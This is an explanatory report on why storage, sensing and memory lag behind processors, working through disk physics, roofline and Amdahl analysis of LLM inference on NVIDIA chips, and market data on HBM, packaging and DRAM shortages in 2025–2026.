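Even the lower projection was far too optimistic. It implies a price of about $3 per TB, but disks cost about $27 per TB in November 2020, according to DSHR's Blog. The density projection was even further off. The densest disks on sale in 2026 hold roughly 3 terabits per square inch, one-sixteenth of what Kryder calculated in 2007.

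The main reason is magnetic stability. A disk's surface consists of tiny magnetic grains, and each bit is a small group of grains that point the same way. Heat makes the grains jitter, and now and then one flips by itself. The average time before that happens is roughly

lifetime = 1 nanosecond × e^(*KV* ÷ *kT*)

where *V* is the grain's volume, *K* is how strongly its material resists flipping, and *kT* is the energy of the heat. With an exponent of 60 a grain keeps its direction for billions of years. With 40 it lasts about seven years, and with 30 about three hours. So a grain that loses half its volume can go from permanent to useless. A material with a higher *K* would keep small grains stable, but it would also resist the head that writes the data, and no known head material can produce a much stronger magnetic field.

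Perpendicular recording, which stands the magnetised regions upright, delayed the problem for a few years from the mid-2000s. Density grew 39% a year from 2003 to 2011, according to Fontana and colleagues, but only 7% a year from 2013 to 2016. The industry's next idea was heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), in which a laser briefly heats the recording spot to more than 400 °C. The hot material is easy to magnetise and becomes stable again as it cools.

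Kryder's team was already working on HAMR in 2005. Enterprise Storage Forum's *Budgeting for Disk Storage, 2010* predicted a major advance in 2013 or 2014. According to Slashdot's *The Billion-Dollar Bet on the Future of Magnetic Storage*, Seagate promised in 2017 to have HAMR drives by 2020. In *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*, Seagate's Trantham (2026) reported just over 15 months of volume shipments by March 2026, so they began in late 2024.

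The 2011 floods in Thailand made matters worse by destroying 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity, according to DSHR's Blog (2017). The average price per GB, which had been falling by about 40% a year, stayed at 10 cents from 2010 to 2012. Many people in the industry expected the old trend to resume once the factories reopened, but by 2014 disks cost seven times what they would have if the trend had continued. The floods explain the jump in price but not the slower progress that followed, because density growth had already slowed from 39% in 2009 to 20% in 2010.

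Money also affected how fast disks improved. Enterprise Storage Forum blamed the recession for a lack of investment in the successor to perpendicular recording. The disk market then shrank between 2010 and 2016, with yearly sales falling from 652 million drives to 425 million and revenue from $33 billion to $27 billion, while flash revenue doubled to $39 billion. In 2005 Kryder had expected disks to move into phones and replace flash cards, but flash replaced disks in laptops instead.

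Disk makers partly offset the slowdown in density growth by putting more disks in each drive. A 4 TB drive had four disks, and a 10 TB drive had seven or eight. The largest drive in 2026, Seagate's Mozaic 4+, holds up to 44 TB on ten disks, according to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*. That is 4.4 TB per disk if the tracks overlap and 4 TB if they don't, compared with about 1.4 TB in 2017. Growth in capacity per disk has therefore recovered to 12–14% a year.

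Seagate expects 10 TB disks in 2032, which would require growth of about 15% a year. HAMR's history is a reason to doubt that date, and the physics gets harder as density rises. At 3 terabits per square inch, a bit measures 21 by 10 nanometres and has room for only a few grains. Trantham lists three obstacles to higher density: smaller grains lose some of their magnetic strength, the head must fly closer to the disk, and a smaller read sensor picks up more noise.

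### Why sensing follows another logic

The chips in cameras and microphones have improved like any others, but the sensors can't shrink as far as digital circuits can. Small disturbances don't affect a digital circuit's output as long as a 0 can still be distinguished from a 1. A sensor has to measure small differences, so the same disturbances can distort its readings.

Light arrives as separate photons, at random. A pixel that collects *N* photons on average will be off by about √*N*, so its ratio of signal to noise is

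*N* ÷ √*N* = √*N*

A pixel half as wide collects a quarter of the light, which halves the ratio of signal to photon noise. The lens also limits detail, because even a perfect one spreads a point of green light over a spot about 2.7 micrometres across at a typical aperture (f/2). Many phone cameras already have pixels smaller than 1 micrometre, so smaller ones would mostly record the same blur in finer steps.

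The circuit that turns the measurement into a number has a similar problem. Each extra bit of accuracy requires halving the noise, which takes about four times the energy when heat causes the noise.

Much of the cost of capturing data comes from things other than the sensor. Suppose a road camera costs $100, and getting permission, mounting it and connecting it cost another $400. If the price of the camera halves every two years, it falls to about $3 in ten years, but the total only falls from $500 to about $403. Medical data requires consent from patients and labels from doctors, and cheaper transistors don't lower the cost of either.

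Gene sequencing improved quickly because newer machines ran its slowest step in parallel, which cut the cost per DNA fragment much as extra arithmetic units cut the cost of a calculation. An hour of driving or a ten-year medical study has no such shortcut.

### Few suppliers and slow factories

A chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes several years to build, so a manufacturer has to commit to it long before it knows what demand will be. If several manufacturers expand at once, they all end up with too much to sell. Most of a factory's costs are already sunk by then, so each does better to keep producing at almost any price that covers materials and power, and prices fall below the full cost of production. *Memory Mania* describes how, in past slumps, DRAM makers that couldn't compete on cost ran short of cash for the next generation of chips, fell further behind and went bankrupt.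 The three large makers that remain, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, therefore have reason to expand cautiously.

Disk makers behave the same way. Seagate reported in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that its price per unit of capacity had risen 10% in a year and its gross margin had reached 53%. Yet it invested only 4.7% of its revenue in equipment and plans to stay between 4% and 6%. Its chief executive, Dave Mosley, told analysts that "we're not really increasing the box count".

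Denser disks explain only part of Seagate's growth, although the company presented them as the source on the same call where it gave the figures. Seagate shipped about 30% more storage capacity than the year before in the same number of drives, while the number of disks inside them grew by 15–20%. Capacity per disk therefore rose by only about 8–13%. The rest of the growth came from putting more disks in each drive, which can't continue once every drive has ten.

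Memory and storage lag behind processors because of where companies invest. Having few suppliers can't by itself explain the lag, since the most advanced processors come from even fewer, with TSMC making about 90% of them in 2024. Kryder noticed in 2009 that companies invested where they had the most know-how, even when another technology had more potential. They also invest in what their biggest customers pay for. For decades most DRAM went into personal computers, whose buyers compared capacity and price and rarely asked about bandwidth, so manufacturers worked on reducing the cost per gigabyte.

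### What HBM costs in wafers

AI companies pay for bandwidth, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes up a large share of the capacity of factories that make ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025), which relays a report in Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reports that 1 GB of HBM takes four times as much manufacturing capacity as 1 GB of standard DRAM. Micron has given a ratio of about three for an earlier generation of HBM.

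There are two main reasons. An HBM chip gives up part of its area to the thousands of vertical wires that run through the stack, so it holds fewer bits per square millimetre. And one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 98% chance of being sound and well bonded, only 78% of the stacks will work:

0.98¹² = 0.78

Suppose the world's factories produce 100 units of ordinary DRAM, then move a tenth of their wafers to HBM. If HBM takes four times as many wafers per unit, they now make 90 units of ordinary DRAM and 2.5 of HBM, so total output falls by 7.5%. DRAM capacity grows by only 10–15% a year, according to TrendForce, so a shift of this size would use up most or all of a year's growth in ordinary DRAM.

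### How much would more investment change?

Two comparisons help separate physical causes from economic ones. TSMC makes logic and SRAM on the same wafers for the same customers, yet logic kept shrinking after SRAM stopped, so money can't explain the difference. HBM and ordinary DRAM store bits in the same kind of cell, but HBM has many times the bandwidth because customers were willing to pay for stacking and wider connections. The low density of memory is therefore mostly a physical problem, while its bandwidth and the amount that factories produce depend much more on investment.

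More money would increase the supply of disks soonest. Seagate needs three to four quarters to turn a new wafer into finished drives, and it has plenty of room in its equipment budget to expand. Toshiba plans to double its production capacity in the Philippines in 2027 (Shilov, 2026, *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity as 30TB-class loom*). Memory would take longer, because existing factories are full and new ones take years to build. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, a review of the chip industry's main research conference in 2025, warns that even the supply of factory equipment could soon become a limit.

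The same review reports that massive research efforts now yield only small gains in density and cost. More research money would probably make some advances happen sooner, and disks might have had HAMR earlier without the recession. But HAMR took about twenty years to go from Kryder's laboratory to volume production, even at a company that badly needed it. A new kind of memory cell could easily take as long.

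A company that wants more sensor data can double its fleet of recording cars within months, but it pays nearly twice as much for twice the data. More spending also can't shorten the time it takes to record ten years of a patient's life.

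## How do engineers find the bottleneck in a running system?

Engineers usually start by working out how much arithmetic a program does and how many bytes it moves. They compare these with the machine's specifications to find the program's highest possible speed and whether arithmetic or memory limits it. They then measure the running system, because the specifications don't show delays such as chips waiting for one another or for a disk.

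### The roofline model

A chip with peak arithmetic speed *P* and memory bandwidth *B* needs at least (operations ÷ *P*) seconds for a program's arithmetic and (bytes ÷ *B*) seconds for its data transfers. If it does both at once, the slower of the two sets the running time. Dividing the number of operations by that time gives the speed:

attainable speed = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

where *I* is the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved.

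*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) plots this formula as a graph of speed against intensity. The line slopes upwards where memory limits the speed and is flat where arithmetic does, like the edge of a roof. The corner is at *P* ÷ *B*, the chip's balance point. A program with fewer operations per byte than this is memory-bound, and one with more is compute-bound.

Williams and colleagues used two AMD processors as an example. The older one could do 17.6 billion operations a second and read 15 GB a second, so its balance point was a little over 1 operation per byte. Its successor had four times the arithmetic speed but the same memory connections, which raised the balance point to 4.4. A program that did less than one operation per byte gained nothing from the new chip. The four scientific programs they tested did between 0.17 and 1.64 operations per byte, so all four were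 memory-bound on the new chip.

Intensity in the roofline model is the number of operations per byte moved to or from DRAM, so a better cache raises a program's intensity even if its arithmetic stays the same. The roof is an upper limit, and inefficient software falls short of it. Programs that requested data inefficiently used as little as 2.7 of the older chip's 15 GB a second. An engineer who finds a program far below the roof should therefore fix the software before buying hardware.

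### When steps run one after another

The roofline model assumes that arithmetic and transfers overlap, but in some programs they take turns. Suppose a share *p* of the running time becomes *N* times faster and the remaining share *s* stays as it was:

speedup = 1 ÷ (*s* + *p* ÷ *N*)

However large *N* is, the speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ *s*. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Amdahl (1967) observed that managing data took up 40% of the instructions in everyday computing, and that this part apparently had to run in sequence. Even unlimited parallel arithmetic would then make a computer only 2.5 times as fast. Amdahl thought that a specialised machine might halve this part but probably couldn't cut it to a third of its size, and put the maximum speedup at five to seven times.

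Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. In a note on a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that the sequential part can become negligible when people use bigger computers for bigger problems. AI laboratories tend to train larger models on faster chips. But making the job larger helps only if the slow part grows less than the rest, and a larger model has more weights to read as well as more arithmetic to do.

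### One chip serving a 70-billion-parameter model

Take a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion weights (also called parameters) of 8 bits each. It fills 70 GB. The chip is an H100, which according to NVIDIA has 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 TB a second and about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. (NVIDIA's headline figure is twice as high, but it applies only to models in which half the weights are zero, in a regular pattern.)

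To generate one token, the chip reads every weight and does one multiplication and one addition with it:

reading: 70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second = 21 milliseconds

arithmetic: 2 × 70 billion ÷ 2,000 trillion per second = 0.07 milliseconds

The workload performs 2 operations per byte on a chip whose balance point is about 590 operations per byte. The arithmetic units are busy 0.3% of the time, so even infinitely fast ones would hardly help.

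Engineers usually raise the intensity by batching, in which the chip reads each weight once and uses it for several users' requests. With *N* requests the intensity is 2*N*, so a batch needs about 300 requests before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights.

The chip doesn't have room for 300. For each request it also stores a KV (key-value) cache, the intermediate results that let the model continue a text without reprocessing all of it. They come from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. The cache grows with every token:

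bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 accounts for the key and the value that the model stores, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention step. Meta's Llama models of this size have 80 layers, 8 KV heads and 128 numbers per head. At one byte per number, that is 164 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens. The weights leave 10 GB free, enough for seven such texts.

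With seven requests, the chip reads 79 GB per step in 23.6 milliseconds and generates 296 tokens a second in total. Its arithmetic units are busy about 2% of the time. The 10% test shows what holds it back:

| Change | Requests that fit | Tokens a second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 296 | |
| 10% more arithmetic | 7 | 296 | none |
| 10% more bandwidth | 7 | 326 | 10% |
| 10% more memory capacity | 13 | 500 | 69% |

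Memory capacity is the bottleneck for total output, although bandwidth limits how fast each user gets an answer. Adding capacity helps so much because the model's weights nearly fill the chip's memory, so 8 GB more almost doubles the space for caches. For the same reason, two chips sharing one copy of the model could serve 68 requests and generate nearly ten times as many tokens as one chip, if exchanging results between them took no time.

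These figures assume that the hardware reaches its specified speeds, that all texts are equally long and that nothing else occupies memory, although real serving software needs a few GB. They also assume an 8-bit cache, since only three texts would fit at 16 bits. The arithmetic excludes attention, which adds about 15% at this length.

Even with unlimited memory capacity, 300 requests of this length would not balance the chip. Requests can share the weights, but each has its own cache. For every new token, reading that cache takes 0.39 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.08 milliseconds, so each added request adds more reading time than calculating time. The figure of 300 holds only for very short texts, and beyond about 1,500 tokens no number of requests balances this chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* states more generally that attention stays memory-bound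 during generation at any batch size.

### Reading, generating and training

When the same chip reads an 8,000-token prompt, it can process all the tokens together because they are available from the start. Reading the weights still takes only 21 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 0.57 seconds, so reading the prompt is compute-bound. To write a 500-token answer, the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. The chip therefore has to read the weights 500 times, which takes more than 10 seconds for a single user.

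Gholami and colleagues demonstrated the difference with two language models that have similar designs and do a similar amount of arithmetic. BERT-Base reads a whole text at once, while GPT-2 generates text one token at a time. The researchers ran both on an Intel server processor, using 8-bit numbers and handling one request at a time. GPT-2 took much longer at every text length. It has to read its weights 128 times to produce 128 tokens, while BERT reads its weights only once, so GPT-2 moved orders of magnitude more data.

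The experiment shows that counting operations predicts speed poorly. It is weaker evidence about busy AI servers, because it handled one request at a time, which is the worst case for GPT-2. Gholami and colleagues note that large batches and tasks with long prompts, such as summarising documents, behave more like BERT.

Newer measurements on AI chips show the same contrast. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (Arif, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips. With a model of 8 billion weights, memory utilisation was about 30% while the server read prompts and 85% while it generated text. With a dense model of 405 billion weights, the figures were about 20% and 65%.

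Reasoning models spend nearly all their time generating text because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In a sample of 100,000 reasoning tasks, 77% of the prompts had 50 to 150 tokens, while 45% of the responses had more than 5,000. Arif and colleagues found that the server spent over 99% of its time on such tasks generating text.

Training resembles reading a prompt, because the model processes many known tokens together and uses each weight many times per read from memory, but it needs far more memory. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) lists three main burdens besides arithmetic: intermediate results that the chip reuses when it adjusts the weights, records that the training method keeps for every weight, and communication between chips. A common recipe keeps 16 bytes per weight. For 70 billion weights that is 1.1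 TB, the memory of 14 H100s, before any intermediate results.

Chips that train a model together also have to communicate at every step to combine their corrections to the weights. If this communication takes 2 seconds after 8 seconds of arithmetic, doubling the arithmetic speed cuts the step from 10 seconds to 6 and raises communication's share of the time from a fifth to a third.

### What profiling adds to the arithmetic

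Profiling means recording what each part of a machine does while it runs. Arif and colleagues used it to find out what happens when a server accepts too many requests. They ran a model with 8 billion weights on one H200 and varied the limit on simultaneous requests from 1,000 to 10,000. At 10,000, the KV caches filled the memory almost immediately. The server then had to suspend some requests and later recompute their caches, and the average time per token rose from 0.08 seconds to 0.48. Requests finished soonest, including time in the queue, when the limit was about 2,000.

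They also tested ways of dividing eight chips among copies of a model with 32 billion weights. Eight separate copies took 857 seconds to finish a set of 2,000 requests. A single copy spread over all eight chips took 686 seconds. It was faster because each chip had 133 GB free for caches instead of 77, even though the chips had to exchange results at every layer. Four copies on two chips each were fastest, at 484 seconds. Sharing weights therefore does give a large gain, as in the worked example, but communication uses up part of it.

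The largest model Arif and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1, was not limited mainly by memory bandwidth. It has 671 billion weights but is sparse, meaning it uses only some of them, about 37 billion, for each token. A router inside the model picks which groups of weights, called experts, to use. Memory utilisation averaged 50–60%, compared with 85% for the 8-billion-weight model. Arif and colleagues attribute the difference to time spent routing tokens to experts and synchronising chips. In support, an arrangement that synchronised chips less often finished in 1,663 seconds instead of 2,047.

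It is uncertain how much of this comes from sparsity. The small model ran as eight independent copies, so its chips never had to wait for one another, while the large one had to be split across all eight. The dense 405-billion-weight model was also split, and its utilisation was also only about 65%, so splitting probably accounts for much of the shortfall and routing for less. The percentages come from NVIDIA's monitoring tool. Its standard memory reading is the share of time that memory was active, which can differ from the share of peak bandwidth in use. Two of the four researchers work for the memory maker Micron, but Micron has little to gain from a finding that more bandwidth would not help much.

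A server can also move KV caches out of HBM into ordinary DRAM, which has far more room, and fetch them when a user continues a conversation or asks another question about a document. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference with KV Offloading* (2026) measured the cost of this on a server with eight H100s. The caches travel over PCIe, the standard link between a computer's main processor and its other chips, so the roofline calculation has to use the bandwidth of that link instead of HBM's. Transfers take longer than arithmetic when the number of cached tokens per new token exceeds

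critical ratio = (operations per new token ÷ cache bytes per token) × (link bandwidth ÷ arithmetic speed)

For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the critical ratio of cached to new tokens was 14 based on the specifications but 2 when measured, mainly because the link delivered 15 GB a second instead of its nominal 64. Ratios in real use are far higher, with a median of 100 in a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 5,000 in a set of questions about books and film scripts. In one test of a different model, with 65,000 cached tokens and 64 new ones, transfers took 99% of the time. The H100s drew on average 28% of their rated power on the conversations and 22% on the books and scripts.

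The test made the link matter as much as possible, because every request had to fetch its cache from DRAM and the server generated only one token per request. AMD also built the server's generation of CPU for the previous version of PCIe, which is half as fast, so a newer machine might transfer more than 15 GB a second.

Idle chips don't always indicate waste. In the worked example, fetching a 1.3 GB cache at 15 GB a second takes 0.09 seconds, while recomputing it takes 0.57, so offloading saves time even though it leaves the arithmetic units almost idle. Low power consumption also means different things for different workloads, since chips typically draw 70–100% of their peak power when they read prompts but only 20–40% when they generate text. On a server that only reads prompts, as this one did, a reading of 28% indicates that the processors are waiting for data, but it would be normal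 on a server that generates text.

### Does each new chip widen the gap?

The balance point rises when a new chip's arithmetic speed grows by a larger factor than its bandwidth. The table lists this point for NVIDIA's main AI chips at equal precision. The last two columns repeat the worked example for each chip, using the same model and 8,000-token texts.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Balance point, 16-bit | Balance point, 8-bit | Requests that fit | Arithmetic units busy |
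|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 153 | 306 | 7 | 4% |
| H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | 591 | 7 | 2% |
| H200 (2024) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 206 | 412 | 54 | 13% |
| B200 (2024) | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 281 | 563 | 83 | 12% |
| Rubin (2026) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 208 | 911 | 166 | 9% |

The balance points are in operations per byte. They are calculated from NVIDIA's published specifications for the A100 and H100, its *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) and its page on the Vera Rubin NVL72. The H200 figures come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The B200 figures are for the version in eight-chip servers. The version in NVIDIA's 72-chip cabinets does about 11% more arithmetic, which would put its balance point at 625 for 8-bit numbers.

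Since the H100, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has stopped widening for 16-bit arithmetic but has kept widening for 8-bit, where Rubin's balance point is three times the A100's. Rubin has 2.4 times the B200's memory bandwidth, 1.8 times its 16-bit arithmetic speed and 3.9 times its 8-bit speed, so NVIDIA evidently designed it for low precision.

Part of the rise from 16 to 8 bits is only a change of units, because each weight takes up half as many bytes. An H100 therefore needs 295 requests at either precision for computation to take as long as reading the weights. Rubin is the exception in the table, with 208 requests at 16 bits and 456 at both 8 and 4. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, the B300, a revised B200, does 1.5 times as many 4-bit operations as the B200 with the same bandwidth, which raises the number of requests from 281 to 422. The gap between compute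 and bandwidth is thus still growing for operators who use the fewest bits.

Rubin's bandwidth is less certain than that of the older chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 22 TB a second at the announcement in January 2026, and NVIDIA's HGX platform page still lists that value as preliminary. At 22 TB a second, the balance points would be 182 and 795, which leaves the pattern unchanged. The difference between integer and floating-point operations matters more than this uncertainty. The A100's 8-bit figure is for integers, while the others are for floating-point numbers. Rubin's preliminary specification lists only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, less than half the A100's rate, so a program that relied on 8-bit integer operations would have a balance point of about 13.

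Other makers' chips fall in a similar range. Based on the specifications in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the 16-bit balance point of Google's chips rose from 166 for the TPU v5p to 313 for Ironwood, released in 2025. Amazon's 8-bit balance point rose from 448 for Trainium2 to 514 for Trainium3. All such figures are calculated from advertised peaks. In an independent test, AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with an advertised 1,307 trillion, so its practical balance point may be about half the nominal one.

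In the serving example, memory capacity made more difference than the balance point. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but holds 54 requests instead of seven, and it generates about six times as many tokens a second. Rubin has a higher 8-bit balance point than the H100, but its arithmetic units are busier because it has room for many more requests.

### When processors wait for storage

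Training data travels from storage to ordinary processors, which prepare it, and then to the AI chips. Software normally loads and prepares the next batch while the chips work on the current one. If loading takes 0.8 seconds and the arithmetic takes 1 second, loading causes no delay. With chips that are twice as fast, the arithmetic takes 0.5 seconds, but each step takes 0.8 seconds because the chips sit idle for 0.3 seconds until the next batch is ready.

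Such stalls appear on a graph of processor activity as gaps between bursts of work. Engineers can confirm the cause by having the chips reuse one batch already in memory. If the steps get faster, loading was the bottleneck; otherwise, the problem is in the chips, their memory or the links between them. The standard utilisation figure from NVIDIA's monitoring tool can't replace this test. It reports the share of time in which the chip was running any program, so a chip can show 100% while its arithmetic units mostly wait for memory.

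Some kinds of data are more likely to cause a stall than others. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so an H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak processes about 940 tokens a second when training a model with 70 billion weights. Ten thousand of these chips process 9.4 million tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, that is 38 megabytes a second, which a single hard disk could supply.

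Pictures are much more demanding. Suppose eight chips train a small image classifier on 20,000 pictures a second, each stored in a 100-kilobyte file. Reading 2 GB a second takes the combined bandwidth of about seven hard disks. But if the program opens the files in random order and each disk can handle 150 accesses a second, the job needs about 133 disks. Packing the pictures into large files that the disks read from start to end reduces the number to seven again. Decoding can then become the bottleneck. If one core of an ordinary processor decodes 200 pictures a second, the job needs 100 cores. NVIDIA built seven picture decoders and seven video decoders into the H100, which moves some of this work onto the chip.

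Slow storage also delays training when the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which training can restart after a failure. At 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of the 70-billion-weight model takes up 840 GB. A single flash card that writes 4 GB a second needs 210 seconds to save it, and in the simplest systems all the chips stop until the save is finished.

Saving less often reduces these pauses, but then each failure destroys more work. A standard approximation for the best interval between checkpoints is

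interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If something in the cluster fails every three hours, the best interval between checkpoints with one flash card is about 35 minutes. Pausing to save then takes about 10% of the chips' time, and repeating lost work takes another 10%. With ten cards working in parallel, saving takes 21 seconds, the best interval falls to 11 minutes and the total loss drops from about 20% to 6%. Many systems shorten the pause further by copying the checkpoint into ordinary DRAM and writing it to storage while training continues. Each write then only has to finish before the next checkpoint is due.

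## How can one tell which component limits the whole industry?

Analysts have to infer the industry's bottleneck from market data, such as who buys how much of each component, at what price and after how long a wait. An engineer can test a server by adding a chip or changing the number of requests, but nobody can increase the world's HBM supply by 10% to see how many more AI chips get made.

An AI chip needs a logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), stacks of HBM and advanced packaging to join them. The usual packaging method is TSMC's CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which sets the logic die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. A chip that lacks any of these is useless, so the smallest-input model fits well:

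finished chips = min(chips' worth of logic, chips' worth of HBM, chips' worth of packaging)

### Reading the market

The most direct sign of a bottleneck is the share of world supply that AI chips use. If they already take nearly all of a component, their designers can't get more by outbidding other buyers and have to wait for new factories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates this share for the four leading US designers, NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon:

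share = (chips made × amount per chip ÷ yield) ÷ world supply

Figures for world supply are rarely public, so Epoch AI estimates it from revenue. TSMC earned $8 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At an estimated $20,000 per wafer, that is 400,000 wafers. If TSMC makes 90% of the world's 3-nanometre wafers, the worldwide total for the quarter was about 445,000.

A low share doesn't prove that a component is plentiful, because other buyers may be taking the rest. In the last quarter of 2024 the four designers used only 64% of the world's HBM, but Chinese companies were stockpiling it ahead of US export controls. The share can also include components in unused chips. NVIDIA had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts their memory as consumed.

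A rising price shows that buyers want more than sellers offer at the old price, but the cause may be cautious sellers as much as eager buyers. Contract prices also react late, because buyers and sellers often fix them months ahead. A component's share of product cost is a weaker sign, since an expensive part can be easy to get. A shortage of cheap parts can also stop production, as in 2021, when carmakers halted assembly lines for lack of control chips that cost a few dollars.

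Order backlogs include tentative orders as well as firm purchases. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent with SK Hynix for more than twice the world's HBM production capacity, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Buyers who fear a shortage may also order the same parts from several suppliers and later cancel. Orders backed by a deposit are better evidence of demand.

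Lead time, the wait between order and delivery, is production time plus time in a queue. Packaging, assembling and testing an AI chip takes about eight weeks even without a queue, so only the wait beyond that indicates scarcity. Duplicate orders also lengthen the queue.

The closest thing to the 10% test is to watch what happens when the supply of one component jumps. If chip production rises and a different component then runs short, chips were the bottleneck. This evidence arrives late, and other conditions have usually changed by then.

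### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the limit in late 2024 and early 2025. The four designers used 98% of the world's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next. TSMC then expanded its capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the designers' share fell to 83% by the second quarter of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from 64% at the end of 2024 to 85% in early 2025 and 97% at the end of that year.

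| Component | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 | Growth | Share of world supply in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 2.6-fold | about 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 2.1-fold | about 87% |
| Logic dies | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 2.3-fold | 10–12% |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 1.9-fold | no estimate |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | 2.4-fold | |

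The figures are for the four designers together. The range for logic reflects small differences between Epoch AI's publications, one of which gives 11%.

One would expect this sequence if packaging had been holding back production. The evidence is confounded, however, because export controls removed Chinese buyers of HBM in the same months and new chips came with more memory. The quarterly shares also depend on assumptions about when NVIDIA used the parts in its inventory, and Epoch AI is more confident in the annual shares. But buyers' behaviour supports the conclusion about HBM. Large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the lithography machines, which makes little sense if they could get the memory by paying a higher price.

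Logic was different because TSMC's most advanced lines, though busy, mostly made chips for phones, computers and networks. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI designers combined. The designers could afford to outbid such customers because logic made up only about 13% of their component costs, so paying double for every wafer would have raised the total by about 13%.

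### More memory or more expensive memory?

HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion rise in component spending. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. If only the cost of HBM is uncertain, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%, so the increase is probably real. The ranges overlap only if the errors in all the other components run in the opposite direction.

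To separate price from quantity, one can write the spending as a product:

HBM spending = chips × GB per chip × price per GB

NVIDIA's H200 has 141 GB of HBM and its B300 has 288 GB of the same generation, so the memory for a B300 costs about twice as much at the same price per gigabyte. However, a B300 has two large logic dies and an H200 has only one, so memory per die rose only from 141 GB to 144 GB. Memory grew more relative to logic between the H100 and the H200, when NVIDIA kept the same processor but increased its memory from 80 GB to 141 GB.

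More memory can account for the whole rise in HBM's share of component spending from 52% to 63%. That rise means designers went from spending $1.08 on HBM for every dollar of other components to spending $1.70, or 1.6 times as much. Memory per logic die rose 1.8-fold from the H100 to the B300. The comparison is rough, because the other designers' chips have different amounts of memory and newer HBM costs more per gigabyte. Epoch AI also bases its estimates on a typical price for each generation, so they could leave out an increase in the price of the same memory. Still, the larger quantity of memory was probably the main reason HBM's share grew until the end of 2025.

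### In 2026, prices took over

The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025) reported that by October 2025 memory makers had moved so much production to AI products that analysts were warning of a shortage of ordinary chips. By mid-2026, Han's *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (2026) described shortages in virtually every kind of memory.

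Micron (2026) reported revenue of $41.5 billion for the quarter that ended in May, 4.5 times as much as a year earlier, while the cost of the goods it sold rose only 10%. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after that cost, rose from 38% to 85%. Making many more chips would have cost much more, so nearly all of the extra revenue must have come from higher prices.

The whole market followed the same pattern. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites an estimate from the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% in a year. Even if manufacturers shipped 20% more bits, the average price per bit would have almost quadrupled. The contract price of a common DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

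Ordinary DRAM even became more profitable than HBM. Counterpoint expected HBM4 to cost about $4 per gigabit, twice the DRAM average. But a bit of HBM needs three to four times the wafer capacity, so a wafer of ordinary DRAM would bring in 1.5 to 2 times the revenue. Manufacturers had agreed on HBM prices in advance, and these were only starting to catch up. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*, reports that SK Hynix expects its 2027 contracts to narrow the profit gap. The bottleneck had thus become factory capacity for DRAM of any kind, and the price of HBM alone would have been a poor guide to it.

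Prices rose more slowly towards the end of the year, but that doesn't mean the shortage was easing. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecast that fourth-quarter prices would rise 10–15% for ordinary DRAM contracts and 15–20% for flash. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expected the leading manufacturers to supply 30–50% less DRAM for the next two to three quarters. This probably describes the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts. It can't refer to total output, since SK Hynix forecast that its own DRAM shipments would grow by about 25% in the fourth quarter alone.

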